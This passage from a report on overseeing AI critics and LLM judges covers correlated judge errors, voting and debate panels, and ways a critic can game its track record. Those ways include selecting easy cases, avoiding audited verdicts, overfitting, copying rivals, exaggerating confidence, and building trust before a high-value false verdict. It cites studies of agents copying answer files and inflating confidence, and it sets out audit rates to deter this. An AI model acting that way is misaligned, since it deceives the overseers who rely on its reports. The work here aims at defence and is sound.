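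*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation changed the result of a significance test in up to 28% of the study's comparisons. The most capable models were more alike, with a correlation of 0.56, even when they came from different companies. At that level, no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones. Two judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of cases if their errors were independent, but on about 6% with a correlation of 0.56.

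A rule that weights judges only by their own accuracy will favour the most capable models, which may also share the most mistakes. If a judge is right 90% of the time, a majority vote among three copies of it is also right 90% of the time. Replacing two of the copies with independent judges that are right only 80% of the time raises the vote's accuracy to 92.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar pattern with real models. Of the combinations tested, panels that mixed leading models with open-weight ones had the most accurate majority votes.

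Shared mistakes can also lead an overseer who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy to trust a panel far too much. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), LLM judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its customers to see which does better. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than they agreed with the real results. Sixteen votes from the same judge were worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

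When all the votes from two different models were the same, their agreement with the real results rose to a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the votes were unanimous in only 21% of the tests.

### Can a panel beat its best judge?

The best single judge is harder to beat than a simple average, and an overseer with good records could just use that judge. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small language models judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions are correct. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Majority votes from the ten possible panels of three drawn from the top five judges were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time, so even the best panel beat Phi-4 by only 0.06 percentage points, well within sampling error.

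Three judges with independent errors, each right 89% of the time, would reach 96.6% by majority vote. This panel fell seven points short of that because its judges' errors overlapped. Fixed weights couldn't have closed the gap, since a weighted vote among three judges always gives the same result as either a simple majority or one judge alone.

The judges in this study could see the reference answers, so their task was mostly to compare each answer with the right one. Some of their shared errors may also have been mistakes in the automatic scoring, which the researchers acknowledge can misread unusual formatting. The result may therefore be weak evidence about panels that have to find faults without a reference answer.

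Voting did worse still in Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues' *STRIVE* (2026), where judges rated how plausible events were. *STRIVE* tested voting on the 30 difficult items meant to seem briefly plausible before the reader rejects them, such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball on a soccer field. A majority vote of six stronger judges was right 48% of the time, while the best of the six was right 57% of the time. For five weaker judges, the figures were 33% and 47%.

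A gap of nine points on 30 items is about three items, and picking the best judge from the same results overstates how well it would do on new items. People also disagreed more about these events than about the other kinds, so some of the judges' errors may be differences of opinion. But all 11 judges got the same five items wrong, so no set of positive weights could have corrected those verdicts.

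Two other studies found little benefit from voting:

- *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked eight LLM judges to predict which of two chatbot answers containing advertising people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The majority vote was right 47.87% of the time under one condition and 50.43% under another, compared with 48.14% and 50.32% for the best single judge. A small model trained on human preferences beat the vote in both.
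- *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined models answering questions rather than judging answers. In every group of three, at least one model knew something that the strongest didn't. Yet the majority vote beat the strongest model in only 9.95% of groups on one benchmark, 4.68% on another and 0.61% on a third.

Many groups in the second study combined a strong model with two weaker ones, where equal votes do the most harm. Accuracy weights would often have prevented that harm by letting the strong model decide. But the groups still wouldn't have benefited from what the weaker models knew, because a fixed weight doesn't indicate which questions a weak model gets right. Using that knowledge requires predicting how reliable each judge is on each case, as Jury-on-Demand does.

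### Pooling marks for law exams

Pooling worked much better for grading German law exams. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) compared models' grades with examiners' on a scale from 0 to 18. It measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones. The table shows two panels of three open models, which received the marking scheme and a sample solution.

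| Panel and exam | Best member | Pooled grade |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models, criminal law | 0.453 | 0.467 |
| Larger models, public law | 0.790 | 0.881 |
| Smaller models, criminal law | 0.336 | 0.488 |
| Smaller models, public law | 0.789 | 0.829 |

None of these gains came from weighting by accuracy. The pooled grade is the median of the three grades for the larger models. For the smaller models, it is the lowest grade, which worked better than the median.

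Grades may be easier to pool than yes-or-no verdicts because errors can cancel even if no judge is exactly right. If an essay deserves 8 points and two judges give it 5 and 11, their average is correct. Taking the lowest grade must work differently, probably by correcting for judges that are all too generous. That would mean the panel gained by removing a shared bias, which an overseer could also remove from a single judge's grades by subtracting a few points.

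The evidence is also limited to 71 scripts from one criminal law exam and 16 from one public law exam, and the researchers used the same scripts to select the panel members and to compare pooling methods. Some of the gains disappeared when the prompt contained less information. GPT-5 alone did better than either panel, at 0.599 in criminal law and 0.911 in public law, so an overseer who could use it would have had no reason to pool these models.

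Examiners' grades are an uncertain standard. *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which many examiners marked the same law answers, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points out of 18. Weighting judges by how well they match one examiner's grades would partly reward them for sharing that examiner's habits.

### Judges that read one another's reasons

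An overseer could also let the judges discuss the case, which might work better than a vote because a vote doesn't use their reasons. When Carro and colleagues tested this, discussion hurt panels made up of copies of the same model and helped mixed panels. Other experiments have mostly found that discussion makes panels worse.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preference between two answers changed when their order was swapped. The pooled verdicts of three different models were slightly more consistent than those of the best of the three. The paper also tested ChatEval, in which copies of one model take on roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist and discuss the answers. The table gives the share of inconsistent preferences, so lower is better.

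| Model and questions | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 0.129 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 0.386 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B, easy | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard | 0.649 | 0.518 |

The one apparent improvement, in the last row, is doubtful. In the paper's main results, the same model scored 0.413 on the hard questions without discussion, better than its score with discussion. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the order of speaking didn't help.

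Across 13 models, the less consistent judges also tended to make more errors on questions with known answers, though a judge can be consistent and still be wrong every time. Feng and colleagues had more success when they asked a judge to write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%.

Laddha and colleagues measured accuracy directly and got a similar result. In their debates, three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's and revised their own for up to five rounds. Every version did worse than its strongest member working alone, by at least 0.69 points. The best panel that combined different models lost 3.29 points, so mixing models doesn't reliably prevent the loss. The researchers suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives judges little to discuss, which makes it easy for a confident, mistaken judge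 to persuade one that was right.

An overseer can use the judges' reasons without asking them to agree. Suppose three models review the online shop's payment change, and two approve it while one objects. If she counted votes, she would accept the change. If she compares their rationales, she may find that all three describe the code in the same way and differ only on whether the provider recognises a repeated request by its card and amount. She can look that up, and the answer matters more than the vote. This method depends on the judges stating the point that decided their verdicts, which they don't always do. It also can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes, because they wouldn't disagree about it.

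## How can a critic game its track record?

Weighting critics by track record assumes that a critic with a good score will also be right when it matters. But a critic can raise its score without getting better at finding mistakes, even if it doesn't plan to. If developers test many versions of a critic and keep the one with the best record, they also keep any tricks that produced that record, just as rewarding persuasion selects for persuasive critiques.

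### Choosing easy cases

Suppose two critics can choose which code changes they review. The first is right about 95% of easy changes and 60% of hard ones, and it reviews 90 easy and 10 hard. The second is right about 97% of easy changes and 70% of hard ones, but it reviews 30 easy and 70 hard. Their overall scores are 91.5% and 78.1%, so an overseer who compares totals will prefer the first, even though it is less accurate on both easy and hard changes.

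An overseer can stop a critic from judging only easy cases by assigning the cases herself and counting a missing verdict as wrong. But this penalizes the critic for saying that a case is beyond its ability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if graders give credit only for definite answers, "I don't know" is never the best response. Alternatively, the overseer can compare each verdict with other critics' verdicts on the same case, but then she has to pay for several reviews of every case.

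A critic may also be able to influence which of its verdicts the overseer checks. If she investigates reported bugs but never approvals, a critic can protect its record by reporting only the bugs it is sure of. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem. Models answered questions and rated from 0 to 1 how much each part of the question had influenced the answer. A verifier could test a part by changing it three times and counting how often the answer changed.

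Suppose a model reports how often changing each part would alter the answer, and a verifier checks a report by running three trials. If the true rate is 50%, three trials can't match it exactly, so an honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average when checked. If the verifier mostly checks parts reported as important, the model can avoid that loss by reporting 0. A simulated agent that maximised its score hid about 37% of the parts this way. When the verifier chose 10% of its checks without regard to the report, the agent was truthful about 98% of the time. Real language models also switched between hiding and honesty when given a table of expected payoffs, but they switched much less when they had to work out the payoffs themselves.

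The equivalent for code is to check some approvals at random. If 3 in 100 approved changes contain a bug, the overseer will check about 33 approvals for every bug she finds.

### Fitting the scored cases

A critic can also do well on the cases used to score it and poorly on everything else. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5 while another model repeatedly rewrote its instructions. On the small subset used for tuning, 80% of its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings. On the full set of 54 code directories, only 51.9% did. Wahi gives the subset's size as 15 in one place and 10 in another. If the subset was 15 of the 54, the judge's ratings matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

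Overfitting may not explain the whole gap. Engineers had rated only 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had rated the rest, so some of the judge's misses were disagreements with that model. The engineer-rated subset was also small enough that a score of 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

Trying many versions makes this kind of luck almost certain. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a critic on the same 20 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one version gets 18 or more cases right, and a developer who picks that version will report an accuracy of at least 90%.

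The scoring software can have weaknesses too. In another of Wahi's experiments, the rewriting model replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program then couldn't read the judge's answers and recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the placeholder as an improvement.

The usual safeguard is a *holdout*, a set of cases that nobody uses for tuning. This leaves fewer cases to tune on, and a small holdout provides little evidence. Most of Wahi's holdouts had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. In the largest test, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain equals only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence of real improvement.

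Wahi also plants a case that no honest system could pass. The idea came by accident from a contract test in which some agents found files containing the expected answers and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, the same system scored 32. One of the 47 expected answers wrongly marked an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so only an agent that had seen the answers would have given it. Adding an impossible case is very easy, but a careful cheat could avoid detection by failing it on purpose.

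### Copying other critics

A critic that can read the other verdicts before giving its own can copy whichever critic has the best record, and will soon have much the same record without examining any code. If it copies a critic that is right 90% of the time, the log-odds formula gives each of them a weight of about 2.2, or 4.4 together. Three independent critics that are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of about 4.2, so the original and its copy can outvote them. Without the copy, the three would win, with odds of 4³ ÷ 9, or about 7 to 1, in their favour.

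The overseer can collect every verdict before revealing any of them. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) likewise has all forecasters report at the same time. AI critics are easy to isolate from one another, but isolated critics can't correct each other's mistakes before they give their verdicts. Isolation also doesn't remove correlated errors among critics built on the same model.

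### Exaggerating to win a ranking

If critics report probabilities, the scoring rule determines whether honesty is their best policy. Suppose a critic believes that the probability of a bug is b and reports r. Its expected Brier score is

(r − b)² + b(1 − b)

Lower scores are better, and the second term doesn't depend on the report, so the critic does best by reporting r = b. A *proper scoring rule* gives an honest report the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning every other report has a worse expected score.

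Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose the overseer instead scores critics by the absolute difference between the report and the outcome. A critic that believes a bug is 49% likely expects to lose 0.4998 if it reports 49%, but 0.49 if it reports 0%. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) pairs an expert in this position with another who is certain that the event will happen. Their real beliefs together clearly favour the event, but a weighted majority algorithm receives one report of 0% and one of 100%, and has to break a tie. The paper also proves that, with absolute error and self-interested experts, no natural algorithm can make average regret shrink to zero.

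A proper scoring rule keeps critics honest only if they care about their expected score. Many contests instead reward only the critic with the best score. Suppose an overseer will keep whichever of two critics gets the better Brier score on one change. One critic believes that a bug is 80% likely and expects its rival to say 90%. If it says 80%, it wins only if there is no bug, which it considers 20% likely. If it says 95%, it wins if there is a bug, so it raises its chance of winning to 80% even though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825.

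Witkowski and colleagues describe the winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games. He modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then submitted the forecast most likely to finish in the top five.

Contestants can also gamble on an outcome that affects many questions. A forecaster who treats a close election as settled will do very well or very badly on every question that depends on the result. If enough forecasters do this, one of them will probably top the ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, which means waiting longer or finding more old questions. It is unclear whether current AI forecasters take such gambles.

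Language models exaggerate their confidence when told that being selected will benefit them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of six agents on 200 web-search tasks. Each agent stated the probability that its material was relevant, and the system used the two agents with the highest probabilities. When the researchers told the agents that they would benefit from selection, average stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat of the question. Of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating, 95.8% crossed the cutoff. Adding a reward based on the Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of such agents still crossed the cutoff.

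The Brier payment wasn't enough to deter small exaggerations, because overstating a probability by d lowers the expected score by only d², while selection brings a fixed benefit. If that benefit is worth 0.04 on the same scale, a critic gains from any exaggeration of less than 0.2 that leads to selection.

### Making honesty pay

One remedy is to subtract the benefit of selection from what the agent receives, so that only the Brier score influences its report. Zhou and colleagues tested this with agents that could look up the expected payoff of each report, and the share crossing the cutoff fell from 75.3% to 2.1%. But the overseer has to know how much the agent benefits from selection. When her estimate was off by 5%, only about 15% of selections matched those that honest reports would have produced. A more elaborate scheme, which also penalized agents for displacing better ones, raised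 this to 46.5%.

Another remedy is a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Instead, they let the scores set each contestant's chance of winning. With two critics, the chance for critic A is

½ + ½ × (B's Brier score − A's Brier score)

In the earlier example, the critic that believes 80% would now expect a 50.5% chance of winning if it honestly said 80% and a 49.4% chance if it said 95%. However, chance almost entirely decides the winner of a single lottery. If there are many unrelated cases, the overseer can hold a lottery for each one and choose the critic that wins the most. This almost always identifies the best critic if there are enough cases, but the number needed can be large. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that, in any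 contest, halving the shortfall in accuracy that the overseer will tolerate in the winner quadruples the minimum number of cases.

Overseers who update weights after each case face a related problem, because critics may care about their share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can reward misreporting even under the Brier score. Suppose 99 of 100 equally weighted critics say that a bug is impossible, and the last believes it is 50% likely. If there is a bug, the other 99 lose weight, so any weight the last critic keeps is a larger share of the total, which gives it more reason to score well in that case. If a completely wrong forecast reduces a critic's weight by 30%, the last critic maximizes its expected share by reporting about 59%.

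Freeman and colleagues solve this by comparing each critic with the weighted average:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (critic's Brier score − weighted average Brier score)]

The shares always add up to 1 without rescaling, so a critic maximises its expected share by being honest. The method's guaranteed limit on regret is weaker than Hedge's, at 96 instead of 34 for ten critics and 1,000 cases, although in tests on real forecasts it did almost as well as a standard algorithm. The method guarantees honesty only from critics that don't plan beyond the next case.

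### Can an ignorant forecaster pass any test?

A series of theorems shows that it is often impossible for an overseer to design a test that exposes a forecaster who knows nothing. The first concerns the *calibration test*, which requires that events given a 40% probability happen about 40% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can also pass, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) describe this result in *A nonmanipulable test*.

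Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test that reliably passes informed forecasters. The argument treats the test as a game in which nature tries to make the forecaster fail:

1. Suppose nature chooses outcomes by some random process, and the forecaster knows which one. She can announce the true probabilities, and the test will probably pass her.
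2. She therefore has a good reply to every process that nature could use.
3. The minimax theorem from game theory says that, in a game like this, a player who can randomise does just as well without seeing the opponent's plan.
4. There must therefore be a single random way of forecasting that will probably pass against every sequence of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test in advance and that the outcomes don't depend on her random choices. It also assumes that the test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts she actually made. Finally, it assumes that the test is likely to pass an informed forecaster whatever process produces the outcomes, and that the tester can't rule out any process beforehand.

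Threatening a penalty doesn't help. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a tester who pays an expert for a theory and fines him if it fails. Suppose the payment is worth 1 to him and the fine costs him 10. If an ignorant expert can pass with 99% probability, he expects to gain 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9, so he accepts the contract.

The result is less worrying for an overseer who tests critics on old code, because she can require 80% of their verdicts to be right. This requirement violates the result's assumption that informed forecasters always pass, since an expert on fair coin tosses would fail, but many bugs are much more predictable than coin tosses. She may still reject an honest critic whose cases are uncertain. Stewart shows that effective tests generally exist if the tester has prior beliefs about the process being forecast and accepts a small chance of failing a true expert.

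An overseer can also restrict the process that generates the outcomes. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster can't game when the outcomes are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. She can roughly meet this condition by shuffling old cases before the test, but she can't shuffle the order in which new work arrives.

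Comparing several forecasters avoids the problem in another way. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, consider two experts who forecast whether unemployment will rise. The tester looks at the months when one said 40% and the other said 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if there are enough of them, at least one expert must fail. A true expert always passes this test in the long run, while an ignorant one fails for all but a small class of possible processes, in a technical sense of "small".

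*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) scores each expert by multiplying the probabilities they gave to what happened. An expert who gave three outcomes 90%, 80% and 70% scores 0.504, while one who always said 50% scores 0.125, so the first is ahead by about 4 to 1. The test can identify the informed expert to any desired precision within a fixed number of cases. An ignorant forecaster can no longer rely on randomising over all the processes nature might use, because an informed rival knows which process is operating and will give higher probabilities to what happens.

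Both tests need some independence among the critics. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test assumes that one expert is informed, and picks a winner even if neither is. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version makes it very hard for two ignorant experts to pass together, but some true experts fail it, and experts who coordinate their random choices can still beat it. Several copies of one model might in effect coordinate without communicating.

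### Being accurate until a valuable case arrives

A critic could also earn an excellent record honestly, then use that trust to get one important false verdict accepted. Overseers would see no warning in the record, because every earlier verdict was right.

Suppose a false verdict would gain the critic G. The overseer audits the verdict with probability q after acting on it, and an audit always exposes the lie. Detection costs the critic future influence worth V. If it is honest, it keeps V. If it lies, it gets G and keeps V with probability 1 − q. Lying therefore pays when

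G + (1 − q)V > V, or G > qV

If a critic caught lying would lose a track record worth $50,000 to it (V), and the overseer audits 10% of verdicts, the critic can expect to profit from any lie worth more than $5,000. To deter a lie worth $20,000, the overseer has to audit more than 40% of the cases where a lie is worth that much. The audit rate must rise in proportion to the value of the lie, so a uniform rate gives the least protection where lies are worth the most. If a lie is worth more than $50,000, even certain detection afterwards won't deter it.

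Auditing before the overseer acts is more effective, because a detected lie then gains the critic nothing. Lying pays only if (1 − q)G > qV, so she needs an audit rate of G ÷ (G + V), which is 29% for a $20,000 lie and 80% for a $200,000 one. But she has to delay her decision until the audit is done.

The usual ways of updating weights put only part of V at risk when a critic lies. With the Hedge settings used earlier, one error cuts a critic's weight by about 13%. If the overseer treats a discovered lie as an ordinary error, the critic loses roughly 13% of V, and at a 10% audit rate the threshold falls from $5,000 to about $650. She could instead dismiss a critic after one detected error, but she often can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, so she would dismiss honest critics too. An honest critic that is right 90% of the time would last only ten audited verdicts on average.

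V also shrinks as a critic nears replacement, and on its last case the threat of losing influence deters nothing. If the critic's influence is worth $500 per case and only ten cases remain, V is at most $5,000, so a 10% audit rate deters only lies worth less than $500.

Rare audits also make rewards depend more on luck. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited 10% of reports and multiplied the audited scores by ten to compensate. The incentives stayed the same on average, but payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as they did with full auditing. In just over half of the rounds, the system audited none of the six agents.

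An overseer can't look up G or V for a language model, and the formula applies only to a critic that weighs a present gain against future influence. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding where to add audits than for setting an exact rate. The audits must also look like ordinary work, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. If a critic can tell which cases the overseer will check, q is effectively zero for all the others.

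## How can reasons and records be used together?

An overseer can use a critic's track record to decide how much to trust a report before reading it, then adjust that trust based on the reasons the report gives. The size of the adjustment depends on how much more common reasons of that kind are in correct reports than in wrong ones.

### Starting from the record

The numbers in this example are invented. A critic reports that the shop's payment change can charge customers twice, and 80% of the flaws it reported in the past were real. Before reading its reasons, the engineer should put the odds that this flaw is real at 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then tells her to multiply those odds by

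(share of correct reports that come with this evidence) ÷ (share of wrong reports that come with it)

Suppose 60% of the critic's correct reports and 50% of its wrong ones come with good-looking reasons. The ratio is 1.2, so the odds rise to 4.8 to 1. A counterexample can raise the odds much more. Here it would be a script that delays the payment provider's reply and produces two charges on the provider's test system, and the engineer would run it herself. Suppose 50% of correct reports and 2% of wrong ones come with a script that passes this check. The ratio is 25, so the odds rise to 100 to 1.

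| What the engineer finds | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Probability that the flaw is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not looked yet | – | – | 0.80 |
| Good-looking reasons | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Poor-looking reasons | 40% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Counterexample that passes | 50% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Counterexample missing or failed | 50% | 98% | 0.67 |

The calculation assumes that the record and the reasons are independent once we know whether the flaw is real. If the engineer measured the percentages across many critics, those percentages may not hold for this critic, because a critic with a good record might write well whether it is right or wrong. The same problem arises if she finds both good-looking reasons and a working script. If every report with a working script also has good-looking reasons, the reasons add no further evidence, and the odds stay at 100 to 1 instead of rising to 120 to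 1.

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports real figures for a similar check. AI agents were given 96 true and 96 false bug reports about large programs such as Firefox, and were asked either to write a test that triggered each bug or to admit that this was impossible. OpenAI's Codex agent, working alone, supplied a supposed proof for 87 of the true reports and 82 of the false ones, a ratio of only 1.06. The AnyPoC system used the same agent and model, but it first checked the facts in each report and finally had a separate agent rerun the test in a fresh environment. It supplied proofs for 63 true reports and 4 false ones.

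That ratio is about 16. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, a proof would raise the probability to 0.98 and its absence would lower it to 0.59. The average cost per report roughly doubled, from $1.26 to $2.61. AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports, which favours it, but it did at least as well on the other half of the data, which came from the projects' own bug trackers. There it supplied proofs for 27 of 48 true reports and 1 of 48 false ones.

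A check is useful only if wrong reports usually fail it. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short programs, explain any fault and propose a fix. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the program's tests 93% of the time. But when they rejected a program labelled correct, 335 of 406 fixes (83%) also passed, because a harmless edit to working code leaves it working. A passing fix would therefore raise the engineer's confidence in the report only from 0.80 to 0.82. A better test is whether the original code fails on an input that the critic names.

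Checks like that can also correct a record based on faulty labels. Counterexamples showed that 79 of the programs labelled correct in Farrag's study were defective. In one group of 39 such programs, a reviewer had already named the defect in 29.

A missing counterexample matters less if critics rarely find one. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked models to find inputs that broke incorrect programs from coding contests. The best models of the time succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs, although one of them could solve nearly half of the problems itself. At a 9% success rate, a missing counterexample would lower the probability that a report is right only from 0.80 to 0.78, even if wrong reports never came with a working one. A missing counterexample probably counts for more with current models. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports large gains from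 training models to produce formal counterexamples to mathematical statements.

### Giving the rater of reasons a record

To get real percentages, an overseer needs past critiques whose verdicts later proved right or wrong. A person or model rates the reasons in each critique, and the overseer counts how often each feature appears in the right group and in the wrong group. Each feature then gets weight only to the extent that it has predicted accuracy, as in the composite that Karvetski and colleagues fitted to forecasters' rationales. If the rater likes long critiques but length doesn't predict accuracy, the ratio of the two frequencies is 1 and the rater's preference has no effect.

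Some features fail this test immediately. One is whether the critic found something to criticise, because in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) every model asked to review a claim found something. A researcher read 100 of these reviews and found that 44 identified the actual flaw and 56 raised other concerns.

Weak features also take a lot of data to measure. By the earlier formula for comparing two accuracies, distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 380 correct reports and 380 wrong ones. Distinguishing 50% from 2% takes only about ten of each, though ten wrong reports are too few to distinguish 2% from 10%. If 2 out of 100 wrong reports came with a working counterexample, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, which would lower the engineer's estimate from 0.99 to 0.97.

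Features can lose their value once critics know that overseers look for them. If critics learn to put good-looking reasons in every report, the ratio falls to 1. It can fall below 1, because a critic with a weak case has more need to make it look good. Suppose good-looking reasons accompany 60% of correct reports and 90% of wrong ones. Seeing them should then lower the probability that a report is correct from 0.80 to 0.73, but an overseer who still used the old ratio would raise it to 0.83.

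She can limit this damage by recalculating the ratios from a random sample of recent critiques. Working counterexamples should be less affected, since a critic can't produce one just by changing its style. The critic might still learn to fool the checker, which is also a risk with DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier.

### When does it help to have someone assign the weights?

An overseer without enough scored cases might ask a trusted person or model to judge the critics. In the simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues, the chairs who weight the reviewers don't know the right answers either. Each chair estimates a reviewer's accuracy by how often the reviewer agrees with it, then applies the log-odds formula. A chair that is right 60% of the time rates a 90% reviewer at 58% and a 60% reviewer at 52%. Both estimates are too low, but they are in the right order, so the weights often still work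 well. A chair that is right only 40% of the time rates the 90% reviewer at 42%, so it gives the best reviewer a negative weight.

When everyone's accuracy was between 50% and 100%, five reviewers with equal votes were right 89.7% of the time. Adding a chair raised this to 93.6%, and adding a second made almost no further difference. Turning one of the five reviewers into a chair instead raised it to 91.3%.

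When accuracies were instead spread evenly over a range that began below 50%, appointing a chair usually made the group less accurate, even if the chair was an extra person and all the reviewers stayed. Turning a reviewer into a chair also reduced accuracy when everyone was well above chance, probably because losing a vote hurt more than the better weights helped. When accuracies clustered around an average, one chair helped unless that average was about 80% or higher.

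An overseer should therefore test a rater on the kind of work at hand before letting it set weights, and use equal weights if she can't. She could also rule out negative weights, so that a bad rater can't reverse good critics' verdicts. Abramowitz and colleagues leave that version for future work. Their model also assumes that mistakes are independent, so it doesn't cover a rater and a critic built on the same AI model.

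### Is a critique easier to check than the work?

All of this is worthwhile only if the overseer can judge a critique better, or with less effort, than she can judge the work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing the work, and that each further level is easier still.

They tested the idea on 32 graduates with multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two of these answers and wrote a critique that ended with their own answer. A third group did the same after reading two critiques as well as the original answers. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5% for the second group and 90.6% for the third, and another level of critique raised it to 93.8%. Accuracy rose in all five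 subjects, usually without people taking longer.

Much of the improvement came from having more attempts at each question. A critique of critiques takes about as much work as five direct answers, and a majority vote of direct answers with the same total effort was right 81.8% of the time in mathematics. Across the five subjects, critiques of critiques beat such votes by 1.6 to 8.8 points. Their lead over equal-effort votes among ordinary critiques was 0 to 4 points. Each subject had 64 questions, so 4 points is fewer than three questions.

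Wen and colleagues then had people read AI-written answers and critiques on questions that the AI answered better than the readers did. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Questions and AI model | Person alone | AI alone | Person reading AI answers | Person reading AI critiques | Person reading AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
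| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who read the AI's answers did better than they or the AI did alone. Additional levels gave less consistent results, and the last one lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. The researchers had removed questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong. An overseer can't remove the questions that the AI always gets wrong, and every answer she reads to those will be mistaken.

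AI models gained little from critiquing themselves in this way. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters read one right answer and one wrong one, its critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time. After two more levels of critique, it did so 52.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the critique was right only 1.1% of the time. These models are small and old, and newer ones may do better.

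The experiments score the final answer to the exam question. They don't test whether someone can tell a sound critique from an unsound one, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Goldberg and colleagues examined cases where two people had rated the same two conference reviews. Leaving out ties, the two raters ranked the reviews in opposite orders about 30% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reviewers rating papers at an earlier conference had disagreed at a similar rate, between 25% and 30%.

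In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had experienced data scientists check 1,131 critiques of AI agents' work in customer service and data analysis. The data scientists judged 49% of the critiques fully correct. Another 26% pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and 25% flagged something that wasn't an error. Each agent's run took 20 to 30 minutes to check, whereas annotating a run from scratch on some other benchmarks takes about two hours. The checkers saved time partly by looking only at the steps a critic had flagged, so the study can't show how many errors the critics missed.

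### Which procedure suits which case?

An overseer can put reasons and records together in several practical ways, and they fail in different places.

| Procedure | Main cost | Main failure | New critics | Questions never resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening out weak rationales | One rating per critique | Loses real flaws that critics explain badly | Suitable | Suitable if the rater has done well on similar questions |
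| Requiring checkable claims | Extra work for critics and checkers | Loses real flaws that critics can't demonstrate | Suitable | Suitable for the parts that someone can check |
| Auditing random cases | Expert time | Too few audits to catch rare errors | Suitable after enough audits | Suitable only if an expert's opinion can replace the answer |
| Keeping records by domain | Hundreds of scored verdicts per domain | Relies on old cases resembling new ones | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

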